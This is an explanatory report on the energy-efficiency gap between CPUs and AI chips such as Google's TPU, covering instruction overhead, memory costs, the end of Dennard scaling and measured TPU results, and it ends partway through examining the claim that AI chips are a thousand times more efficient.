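# How far CPUs are from optimal hardware for neural networks, and what specialised and neuromorphic chips can gain

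## What does a neural network need from a chip?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Running one consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Any processor can do this, but some use far more electricity than others. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is built to run any program well, and it spends most of its energy on things other than this arithmetic. AI companies therefore run their networks mainly on chips designed or adapted for the purpose. Forecasts of AI progress depend on how far CPUs fall short of optimal hardware, how much of that gap newer chips have closed, and how much room for improvement remains.

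### One small layer, worked by hand

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has one weight for every pairing of an input with an output, so six in all. To compute each output, the processor multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One popular choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

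Suppose the inputs are 4, 1 and 0. The weights leading to the first output are 0.5, −1 and 2, and those leading to the second are −1, 3 and 0. The first sum is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The second is −4 + 3 + 0 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The pair (1, 0) then becomes the input to the next layer.

A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The example took six. In matrix notation the layer is y = f(Wx), where x holds the inputs, W holds the weights and f is the non-linear function. A layer with n inputs and m outputs takes n × m MACs. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on hardware for such networks, counts 341,000 MACs per image for LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and 724 million for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Both networks also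 use convolutional layers, in which a small window of weights slides across the image, but software can rewrite these as matrix multiplications too. A language model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, needs roughly 175 billion MACs for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, because it uses each weight once per token.

### Properties that hardware can exploit

The two outputs in the example do not depend on each other, and a chip with six multipliers could form all six products at once. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) ranks this parallelism first among the reasons why specialised processors do better. The parallelism in a matrix multiplication has especially low overhead, because one instruction can make many arithmetic units apply the same operation to different values (SIMD, "single instruction, multiple data"). The chip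 then fetches and decodes that instruction once instead of once per value.

The order of the work is also fixed in advance. In a web browser or a spreadsheet, what the processor does next often depends on the result it has just computed. In the small layer, the matrix sizes determine the order of the MACs, regardless of the values. Sze and colleagues point out that a designer can therefore choose one efficient route for the data through the chip and keep to it. Some newer models loosen this a little. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice depends on the token.

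Networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic. A general-purpose CPU usually works with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while inference (running a finished network) regularly uses 4, 8 or 16 bits, according to Hennessy and Patterson. Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and to move. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes how language models beyond about 6.7 billion weights develop a few channels whose values are often around a hundred times larger than the rest. Plain rounding to 8 bits then damages the output badly, so engineers have had to find ways to treat those channels separately.

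Weight reuse matters because each MAC needs three memory reads (the weight, the input and the running sum) and one write (the new sum). For AlexNet's 724 million MACs, that comes to nearly 3 billion memory accesses. If they all went to the large memory outside the processor, they would use far more energy than the arithmetic. Sze and colleagues calculate that a chip that keeps values close to its arithmetic units, and uses each one as often as possible before discarding it, could in the best case need only 61 million such accesses, about one for each of AlexNet's weights. The simplest way to reuse weights is batching, which means processing several requests together. Ten inputs to the small layer would need sixty MACs but still only six weights.

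A chip can also save work by skipping zeros. The third input in the example was 0, so two of the six MACs contributed nothing, and the layer passed another 0 to the next layer. Real networks contain many zeros, and engineers can often set more weights to zero without losing accuracy. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, note that when zeros fall in irregular places, the chip must do extra work to record where the nonzero numbers are, and some of its units run out of work before others. Regular patterns, such as exactly two zeros in every group of four weights, avoid most of these problems but give up some of the possible saving.

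### The chips and their memories

A CPU has a modest number of sophisticated cores, each able to run its own unpredictable stream of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built to draw images, has many simpler cores that apply one instruction to many values at a time. GPUs are programmable, and Nvidia's recent ones also contain dedicated units for multiplying small matrices.

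Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) takes specialisation further. The first version had a grid of 256 by 256 MAC units working on 8-bit numbers, enough for 65,536 MACs per clock cycle. The units form a systolic array, in which each one passes its result directly to a neighbour, so intermediate results don't have to return to memory between steps. A fixed-function chip, the most specialised kind, does one job with code that rarely changes. Specialisation is risky because a new type of layer that the chip doesn't support has to run elsewhere, and moving the data there and back can use up the savings. In this report, an "AI chip" is any processor designed or adapted mainly for neural networks, including data-centre GPUs as well as TPUs.

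All these chips arrange their memory in levels, because larger memories are slower and take more energy to read. Registers sit next to the arithmetic units and hold a few kilobytes or less. On-chip memories farther out hold hundreds of kilobytes to many megabytes. DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, holds gigabytes and uses roughly a hundred times as much energy per access as a small on-chip memory. Data-centre chips use a fast form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks right beside the processor. In a CPU, the middle levels are caches, which the hardware fills automatically with recently used data. The TPU has no such caches. Software schedules its loads in advance, which is possible only because the order of the work is fixed.

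### Training, inference and decode

Training finds the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error (the "loss"), and then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The backward pass consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, but training demands more of the hardware than inference does. The chip must keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them, and the small corrections to the weights usually require more precise numbers.

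Inference in a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and reuses each weight across the prompt's tokens. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip has to read every weight from memory, use it once and read it again for the next token.

Patel and Singh express the consequence with a standard formula, the roofline model. Achievable speed is at most the smaller of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte read. For example, a chip might be able to do 1,000 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and read 4 trillion bytes per second. With one-byte weights, decoding a single request takes two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip can reach at most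 8 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. Serving 125 requests in one batch would allow 250 operations per byte, enough in principle for the chip to run at full speed.

In practice batching helps less than this, because each conversation also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. Patel and Singh put this cache at 43 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights in 16-bit numbers. A hundred such conversations would need about 4,300 gigabytes of cache. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) see decode as the phase that current GPUs and TPUs serve badly. They note that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

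### Measuring efficiency

The basic quantity is energy per operation, in joules. Unless stated otherwise, it includes the energy for moving data and controlling the chip as well as for arithmetic. Its inverse is the number of floating-point operations per joule, FLOP/J, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt. If the imaginary chip above draws 1,000 watts, about what a current AI chip draws at full load, its peak efficiency is a trillion FLOP/J, or one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. A MAC counts as two operations, so it uses two picojoules.

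These peak figures apply only when every unit on the chip is busy. At 0.8% utilisation and an unchanged 1,000 watts, each operation would use 125 picojoules. Real chips draw less power when their arithmetic units sit idle, so the true figure is lower, but comparing peak figures can still mislead by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues add that measured efficiency depends on batch size, text length, number format and whether the tester counted the power used by the memory, the network and the host computer. A FLOP/J figure is of little use without those details, and one chip's 4-bit figure can't safely be compared with another's 16-bit figure.

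Comparisons of chips for inference depend heavily on the measure used. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The test case is an AI agent with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200, a far larger lead than peak 8-bit arithmetic would suggest, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The world's installed capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, against 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit arithmetic (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). But the index is a calculated estimate, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300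 delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

Buyers also care about price-performance, the computation they get per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares Nvidia's P100, which cost $5,700 in 2016, with its H100, which cost $34,000 in 2022. The H100 cost six times as much but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Price-performance doesn't account for energy efficiency, so a cheap chip with a large electricity bill may be a poor purchase. Ma and Patterson therefore prefer to divide realistic performance by the total cost of owning the system.

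### Why smaller transistors stopped saving energy in proportion

For about three decades, chip designers could count on efficiency improving without special effort. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed how to shrink a transistor, the electronic switch used to build chips, without spoiling its behaviour. Reducing every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values also reduces each transistor's capacitance, its capacity to hold charge, to 0.7. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance times the voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third. The transistor can also switch about 40% faster. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the heat from that area stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

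The weak point was the voltage. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, but a small current still leaks through below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The electrons' thermal energy sets how steeply it grows, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, described the problem in 2005, while it was happening. By its figures, lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts multiplies leakage a hundredfold. Lowering the threshold further would have caused too much leakage, and designers could not lower the supply voltage much without making the transistors slow. From the 130-nanometre generation onward, the supply voltage therefore fell slowly or not at all.

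Because voltage no longer falls, a generation of shrinking cuts switching energy per transistor only to about 0.7 of its former value. Twice the transistors at 0.7 of the energy produce 40% more heat from the same area, even at the same clock speed. According to Hennessy and Patterson, Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had nearly disappeared by 2012. Transistors kept getting smaller, but chips could no longer run all of them at full speed without overheating. From then on, the way to do more with the same power was to waste less of it. Horowitz and colleagues had already named specialised hardware as one of the few techniques that could improve both speed and energy use, because it removes overhead work that a general design has to perform.

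### Distance from what?

We can only say how far a chip is from optimal once we have specified the optimum. In this report, "headroom" means the factor by which efficiency could still rise, always relative to a stated reference.

One reference point for a CPU is the best chip available now. This gap is the easiest to establish, because an engineer can run the same network on both machines and measure the power, and a buyer can close it by changing hardware. Another is the physical limit of silicon, which is the least energy that a chip made of conventional transistors and wires could use for the same computation. Nobody can measure that limit directly, so estimates of it rest on assumptions about voltages, wire lengths and number formats. The CPU's gap to the limit is its gap to the best chip multiplied by that chip's own gap to the limit. For example, with invented numbers, if a CPU used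 50 times the energy of the best AI chip, and that chip used 10 times the minimum for silicon, the CPU would use 500 times the minimum. The factor of 50 would matter to someone replacing CPUs today, and the factor of 10 to someone predicting the chips of the 2030s.

The human brain is a different kind of reference, a working device that runs on little power. It has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections between them. It does not perform MACs in any known number format, so any figure for its efficiency in FLOP/J depends on how many operations we count for each signal crossing a connection. Even a reliable figure would describe living tissue and would not show whether silicon could match it.

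Forecasters need these factors because the computation available to AI is roughly power × time × FLOP/J. At a trillion FLOP/J, a gigawatt running for 100 days allows at most about 9 × 10^27 operations, and doubling the efficiency doubles that total without using more power. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 27% of the growth in training computation to better chips, 40% to more chips and 33% to longer training runs. If silicon chips can still become much more efficient, better chips could keep contributing to growth for years after transistors stop improving quickly. If they have little room to improve, growth will have to come from buying more chips, finding the electricity for them and running them for longer.

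## Where does a general-purpose CPU spend its energy?

A CPU runs a program as a series of instructions, each specifying one small action, such as multiplying two numbers. The multiplication uses very little energy. The CPU uses far more to determine the next action and bring the numbers to the arithmetic unit. Unless the programmer takes special care, it repeats these steps for every MAC.

### One instruction, step by step

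Suppose a CPU uses one instruction to perform one MAC in a layer with 8-bit weights and inputs. It fetches the instruction from the instruction cache, a small on-chip memory that holds the part of the program now running. It then decodes the instruction's bits to find which operation to perform on which registers. Control logic determines when the instruction can safely go ahead. The CPU reads the weight, the input and the running sum from registers, the arithmetic unit multiplies and adds, and the CPU writes the new sum back to a register.

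Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem*, estimated the energy that operations like these use on a 45 nm chip, and hardware designers still quote these estimates. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, updated them to 7 nm. The figures below are in picojoules (pJ), and the memory rows give the energy needed to read 64 bits.

| Operation | 45 nm (Horowitz) | 7 nm (Jouppi and colleagues) |
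|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Read from an 8 KB on-chip memory | 10 | 7.5 |
| Read from a 1 MB on-chip memory | 100 | 14 |
| Read from ordinary external DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 |

At 45 nm, an 8-bit MAC uses 0.23 pJ: 0.2 pJ for the multiply and 0.03 pJ for the add. (A running sum needs more than 8 bits, which adds a little.) *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) gives figures for the rest of the instruction: about 10 pJ to read the instruction cache, 6 pJ for the registers, and 20 to 40 pJ for control in a CPU that runs several instructions at once. If control takes 30 pJ, the instruction uses about 46 pJ, 200 times as much as the MAC inside it.

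The CPU also has to load the weight and the input into registers. Each load instruction uses the same 46 pJ, plus 10 pJ to read the data cache. The two loads and the MAC instruction together use about 158 pJ, nearly 700 times the energy of the arithmetic. This total excludes the instructions that step to the next weight and check whether the loop has finished.

The share of an instruction's energy that goes to arithmetic depends heavily on the number format. In Hennessy's breakdown, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 8% of its instruction's energy, while the 8-bit MAC takes about 0.5%. Short formats greatly reduce the energy used for arithmetic, but a CPU that does one operation per instruction saves little overall, because the other 46 pJ do not change.

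Newer manufacturing has made the imbalance worse. Between 45 nm and 7 nm, the energy of an 8-bit MAC fell by about two thirds, while the energy of reading a small on-chip memory fell by only a quarter. One such read used as much energy as 43 MACs at 45 nm, and as much as nearly 100 at 7 nm.

### Why control costs so much

Control takes the largest share of the energy because CPU designers spent decades making unpredictable programs run fast. A modern core starts four or more instructions per clock cycle and passes each through a pipeline of 15 or so stages, so about 60 instructions are in progress at once. Around 15 of them are branches, points where the program may go one way or another. Instead of waiting for each branch to be resolved, the core predicts the outcome, continues, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Hennessy calculates that for a 90% chance of predicting all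 15 branches correctly, each prediction must be right about 99% of the time.

Matrix multiplication needs little of this machinery because its order of work is fixed, and the branch at the end of a loop almost always goes the same way. But the core still uses power to track dependencies between instructions and reorder them.

Evangelos Vasilakis measured the energy per instruction of two Arm phone processors, the simple Cortex-A7 and the faster, more elaborate Cortex-A15. A simple integer instruction took 50 to 80 pJ on the A7 and 200 to 450 pJ on the A15 (results reproduced in DeHon's 2017 lecture slides). Both run the same kind of code, so most of the A15's extra energy goes into speeding up code that is hard to run fast.

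But even very simple processors spend little of their energy on arithmetic. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008) breaks down the energy use of an efficient embedded processor, the sort found in a phone or camera, which does none of the guessing and reordering described above. Supplying instructions took 42% of the energy, supplying data 28%, the clock and control logic 24%, and arithmetic 6%. Only 59% of the arithmetic energy went on operations the application had asked for, and the rest went on updating loop counters and calculating memory addresses. Useful arithmetic therefore took about 3.5% of the total.

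The layout of the chips differs in a similar way. Hennessy compares a core of Intel's Skylake CPU with Google's first TPU:

| Share of area | Skylake CPU core | First TPU, without its connection pads |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 21% | 39% |
| Memory | 33% (caches) | 44% |
| Control | 30% | 2% |
| Other | 16% | 15% (interfaces) |

Most of the CPU's "other" is memory management, which translates program addresses into physical ones. The comparison is a little uneven, since one column describes a single core and the other a whole chip. It also understates the difference in arithmetic. The TPU's arithmetic share is less than twice the CPU's, but the TPU has over 100 times as many MAC units because its 8-bit integer units are much smaller than the CPU's wide floating-point units.

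### Spreading the overhead over many MACs

CPUs have long had SIMD instructions, which reduce this overhead by sharing one fetch and decode among a whole vector of values. A 512-bit vector holds 64 values of 8 bits each.

Horowitz's and Hennessy's numbers allow a rough estimate of the gain. The instruction cache and control together cost about 40 pJ, and N MACs can share that. The registers are different, because a vector 16 times as wide delivers 16 times as many bits. If register energy grows in proportion to the number of bits, the 6 pJ for a 32-bit operation becomes 1.5 pJ for each 8-bit MAC, however long the vector. The energy per MAC is then about

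40/N + 1.5 + 0.23 pJ.

With 16 MACs per instruction this gives 4.2 pJ per MAC. With 64 it gives 2.4 pJ, about a twentieth of the energy with one MAC per instruction, but the arithmetic is still only a tenth of the total. An infinitely long vector would reach 1.7 pJ, more than seven times the energy of the arithmetic alone. The estimate is crude because wide registers use somewhat less energy per bit than narrow ones, wide units need extra control, and loads from the cache would add more. But it explains why longer vectors stop helping after a while. Once N is large, nearly all the remaining energy is spent moving data in and out of registers, and longer vectors don't reduce that energy per MAC.

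### A video encoder taken apart

In the classic study of this overhead, *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) started with a chip of four simple processors running an H.264 encoder, software that compresses high-definition video. They changed the processors step by step until the design resembled dedicated hardware, recording the energy used at each stage. They compared the results with an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for this one job.

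The unmodified processors used 500 times as much energy per video frame as the ASIC. An elaborate CPU, the 2.8 GHz Intel Pentium 4, did no better. It needed about 2,000 millijoules per frame, against the ASIC's 4, even with highly tuned code that used SIMD instructions. Hameed and colleagues pointed out in a 2010 conference talk that adding cores would not have helped, because extra cores finish the frame sooner but use the same energy per frame.

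Each instruction on the base machine used about 140 pJ. Removing all of the energy spent on instruction fetch, which a dedicated chip avoids because it has no program to read, would have raised efficiency by less than a third. The CPU would still have used energy to read the registers and the data cache, pass values down the pipeline and run the control logic.

Removing all of those as well, and keeping only the energy of the functional units (the parts that do the arithmetic), would have cut energy use by a factor of 20. The functional units were wasteful too. They used roughly 5 pJ per operation, while the 8-bit and 16-bit operations in video encoding can need well under 1 pJ, because a general-purpose unit is built to handle 32-bit numbers and many kinds of operation. To get from a factor of 20 to 500, a designer also has to replace the functional units.

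Hameed and colleagues first tried techniques that ordinary CPUs and GPUs use. They added SIMD units that worked on 8 to 18 values at a time, let the processor issue two or three operations per cycle, narrowed the arithmetic to the width the data needed, and fused common pairs of operations into single instructions. Together these changes made the encoder 14 times faster and cut its energy tenfold, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC. Even with more than ten operations per cycle, around 90% of the energy was overhead, about what the rough formula above predicts.

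They then built custom units for each stage of the encoder. The most demanding stage, motion estimation, searches the previous frame for the block most similar to a given block of pixels. It compares two blocks by subtracting them pixel by pixel and adding up the absolute differences, and repeats this for many candidate positions. The custom unit performed 256 of these subtract-and-add steps per cycle. Its special registers fed all 256 at once and could shift the whole comparison image one pixel in any direction, so moving to the next candidate needed hardly any new data from the cache. The unit wrote only the finished sums back to a register.

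With such units, the whole encoder used 160 times less energy than the base machine and came within a factor of three of the ASIC, at the same speed. Arithmetic now took about 40% of the energy in motion estimation. Each instruction to the units did up to 256 operations, so fetching and decoding it added little energy per operation.

This gain required two or three special units for each stage, and designing them took close knowledge of both the algorithm and the hardware. The final step of H.264, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, works on one symbol at a time, so SIMD barely helps. This step used only 1.7% of the energy at the start, but the overall gain could not have exceeded about 60 times without improving it. Custom instructions cut its energy eightfold, a much smaller reduction than in the other stages.

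Dally and colleagues were more optimistic about programmable chips. Their experimental processor, ELM, kept ordinary arithmetic units and changed only how instructions and data were supplied. It held short loops in a tiny instruction store beside the arithmetic units, at 0.1 pJ per bit instead of 3.4 pJ from the cache, and gave each unit its own four-entry register file. ELM was 23 times as efficient as a conventional embedded processor and used only 1.5 to 3 times the energy of dedicated hardware. The two results are consistent because the operations differed in size. An average arithmetic operation used 10 pJ in Dally's study but a fraction of a picojoule in Hameed's, so a given overhead was a much larger share of the energy in Hameed's study, and there was more to gain from spreading it over many operations.

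### Slow software is a separate problem

People sometimes quote gaps much larger than 500, but these usually include the waste from badly suited software. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson et al., 2020) gives the best-known example, in a chart that Hennessy reproduces. One matrix multiplication runs 63,000 times faster on the same 18-core Intel computer after changes to the program. The speedup combines factors of 50 from switching from Python to C, 7 from using all the cores, 20 from using memory better and 9 from SIMD instructions.

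MIT teaches the example in smaller steps. The timings below, for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, come from Schardl (2023), *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, and course slides by FastCode (2024). They differ slightly from those in the published paper.

| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the loops in a better order | 178 | 118 |
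| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 385 |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into blocks that suit the caches | 1.3 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Programmer writes the vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Every version does the same 69 billion MACs. The Python program takes about 300 nanoseconds per MAC, on the order of a thousand clock cycles, because the interpreter runs many machine instructions to work out what each line means and what type of number it is handling. Changing the order of the loops makes the program 6.5 times faster without changing the arithmetic, because the CPU then reads adjacent numbers in memory, and each trip to a slower memory brings in several useful values instead of one.

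These speedups don't translate directly into energy savings. Sharing the work among the cores made the program 18 times faster, but 18 busy cores also draw much more power than one, so by the argument in Hameed and colleagues' talk, sharing the work should save little energy per MAC. Leaving that step out reduces the factor of 53,000 to about 3,000, which is a better guess at the energy saving, but still only a guess.

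Pure Python is also an unrealistic place to start. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a post by a developer of a faster Python interpreter, describes Python as "completely unsuited" to this problem and predicts exaggerated results. Someone who runs a neural network from Python almost always calls a library that experts have already tuned. Intel's library, MKL, took 0.41 seconds on this task, practically the same as the best version in the table. Most users therefore avoid the software waste without knowing it, so a fair comparison between a CPU and an AI chip has to start from the table's bottom row.

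The best program, in the bottom row, reached 42% of the CPU's peak arithmetic rate, so perfect software could have made it a little over twice as fast. The remaining waste is in the hardware, because the CPU would still spend energy decoding instructions, moving vectors through registers and running its control logic. The example also uses 64-bit numbers. A neural network with 8-bit weights fits eight times as many values into each vector, a gain that comes from the network's tolerance for imprecise arithmetic rather than from better programming.

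### From video to neural networks

Motion estimation and matrix multiplication both repeat one small step that ends in a running sum, in a predictable order, and both use each value they fetch many times. The remedy that worked for video should therefore work for neural networks, and Google's engineers designed the TPU around it. Jouppi (2025) writes in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the project's first insight was that control, on-chip memory and register accesses dominate the energy of matrix multiplication on CPUs. The TPU's grid of 256 by 256 units reuses data from memory or registers more than 100 times, and the overhead per operation falls by more than a factor of ten. Hennessy adds that the register accesses the grid avoids would have used more energy than the grid itself.

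Specialised hardware is in one respect easier to build for neural networks than for video encoding, because a single matrix unit can do most of the computation in almost any network, while the encoder needed new custom units for each stage. Networks also have little that resembles the encoder's final stage, which was hard to improve. In *Convolution Engine*, Qadeer, Hameed and colleagues (2015) tested a programmable unit for a family of image and video tasks that all slide a small window across the data. Its efficiency was within a factor of two to three of units built for a single task, and almost ten times that of SIMD for most applications. This suggests that hardware can stay fairly flexible as long as it matches the way the data moves.

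The factor of 500 doesn't carry over, however, because it applies to small integer operations. According to Hameed and colleagues, floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy, so a processor with ten floating-point units working in parallel is already close to the best efficiency possible for that kind of program. A network in FP32 therefore has less overhead to remove than one in INT8. They also expected engineers to rewrite floating-point programs to use low-energy integer operations, since large savings are available only there. AI developers have done much the same by moving to shorter number formats.

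The gap also depends on the processor used as the baseline. Hameed's base processors had no SIMD instructions, whereas current server CPUs have wide ones and tuned libraries that use them. The remaining factor of 50 may still be too low for such a CPU, because the Pentium 4 used SIMD and needed 500 times the ASIC's energy. Its elaborate control logic used much of the energy that SIMD saved. Neither number can replace a measurement on a real neural network.

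*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that about half of a CPU chip's power goes to its on-chip memory, and that external DRAM raises the memory system's share of total power well above half. Better arithmetic units with the same memory system can therefore improve efficiency by less than a factor of two. Hameed and colleagues likewise warn that when memory accesses dominate a program's energy use, a dedicated chip and a processor will use similar amounts.

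How much this limits an AI chip depends on how often the network uses each weight it reads. *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019), a chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, lists six networks that made up 95% of Google's inference work in 2016. They performed between 64 and 2,888 operations for every weight fetched, partly because of batching, so the energy of each read was spread over many operations. A language model decoding for a single user performs two operations per weight. By Horowitz's figures, fetching a one-byte weight from ordinary DRAM takes at least 160 pJ, about as much as two loads and a MAC instruction on a CPU. When running such a model, even a chip with no instruction overhead could spend more than 99% of its energy reading weights.

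## How large is the measured gap between CPUs and AI chips?

In 2013, Google projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing demand on its data centres. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with the server CPU and GPU that Google was using at the time.

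### How a systolic array works

Each cell of the TPU's 256-by-256 grid holds one weight, which the chip loads before the computation starts. Inputs enter from the left. A cell multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

The small layer from the first section, with inputs 4, 1 and 0, needs a grid of three rows (one per input) and two columns (one per output). The first column holds the weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and the second holds −1, 3 and 0. Each input enters one cycle later than the one above it, so that it meets the right partial sum.

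| Cycle | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | idle |
| 2 | 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1 | 4 × (−1) = −4 |
| 3 | 1 + 0 × 2 = **1** | −4 + 1 × 3 = −1 |
| 4 | free for the next inputs | −1 + 0 × 0 = **−1** |

The correct sums, 1 and −1, leave the bottom of the grid. The chip read each input from memory once, although two cells used it, and wrote back only completed sums. In the TPU, 256 cells use each input. The next list of inputs can follow one cycle behind the first, so a busy grid completes 256 sums per cycle. One 12-byte instruction can keep the grid working for thousands of cycles. At 700 million cycles per second, 65,536 MACs per cycle, each a multiplication and an addition, come to 92 trillion operations per second.

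### What Google measured

The test used the six Google networks mentioned in the previous section, including part of Google Translate and one of the networks in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Two consisted of fully connected layers like the example above, two were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, and two were convolutional. Convolutional networks accounted for only 5% of the TPUs' work, although most chip designers were concentrating on them at the time.

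| | Haswell CPU (18 cores) | K80 GPU (one of its two dies) | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak operations per second | 2.6 trillion (8-bit) | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 92 trillion (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Measured power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Average speed, CPU = 1 | 1 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 14.5 to 29.2 |

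In the last row, the lower figures weight all six networks equally and the higher ones weight them by how much Google used them. The TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU on average, even though its transistors were a generation older. The speedup varied widely, from 1.2 times on one recurrent network to 71 times on one convolutional network.

The TPU's headline energy result was 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the GPU and CPU. Against the CPU alone, the advantage was 41 to 83 times, counting only the TPU's own power. But a TPU needs a host server to work, and including the host's power reduces the advantage to 17 to 34 times. The lower range suits a comparison of whole machines, while the higher one describes what a company gains by adding TPUs to servers it already runs. In one such test, adding four TPUs to a CPU server raised its power draw by less than 20% and ran a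 convolutional network 80 times faster.

Both figures also apply to a busy machine. At 10% load the TPU drew 88% of its full power, because its designers had no time to add power-saving features, while the CPU drew 56% of its own. Google's servers were rarely fully busy, so the TPU would have cut the electricity bill by less than the full-load figures suggest.

### Why the GPU barely beat the CPU

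On paper, the K80 die had twice the CPU's floating-point speed and three times its memory bandwidth, but in practice it was hardly faster because users were waiting for the answers. Processing requests in bigger batches raises throughput, but each request takes longer. For one of the fully connected networks, the developers required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds, which limited the batch size.

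Jouppi and colleagues therefore had to cut the batch on the CPU and GPU from 64 requests to about 16, which reduced the GPU's throughput to 37% of its maximum and the CPU's to 42%. The TPU met the response-time limit with batches of 200 and kept 80% of its maximum. Its timing is predictable because it has no caches, branch prediction or other features that speed up the average request but leave some requests slow. Google also ran the K80 GPU without its faster "Boost" clock, because servers with all their cards installed could not supply enough power and cooling for it.

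### Where the figure of 200 comes from

The TPU had 34 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the CPU it was replacing. To keep its grid full, a network had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times. The fully connected network with the 7-millisecond limit used each byte 200 times, so the roofline model predicts 15% of peak speed. The chip achieved 13%. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks in this way.

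The engineers then modelled a TPU with the K80's type of memory, which would have had more than five times the bandwidth. Average performance rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, or 1.9 to 3.2 after allowing for communication with the host. Raising the clock speed by half without changing the memory did almost nothing. The server's power would have risen only from 861 to about 900 watts, so the advantage over the CPU in operations per watt grew to between 69 and 196 times excluding the host's power, or 31 to 86 times including it. The "200 times" that people quote is therefore the top of the range that excludes the host, for a chip that Google simulated but did not build.

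### The thousandfold claim

Writers on AI policy often state that AI chips are up to a thousand times more efficient than CPUs. The usual source is *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Khan and Mann estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than the best CPUs of the time. They equate a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement driven by Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

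A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so 26 years implies one doubling every 2.6 years, or about 30% a year. *Compute Governance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives only the upper end of the range, "up to a thousand times", leaving out the lower end of tens of times. It also gives about 20 years instead of 26. Ten doublings would take 20 years at the classic pace of one every two years.

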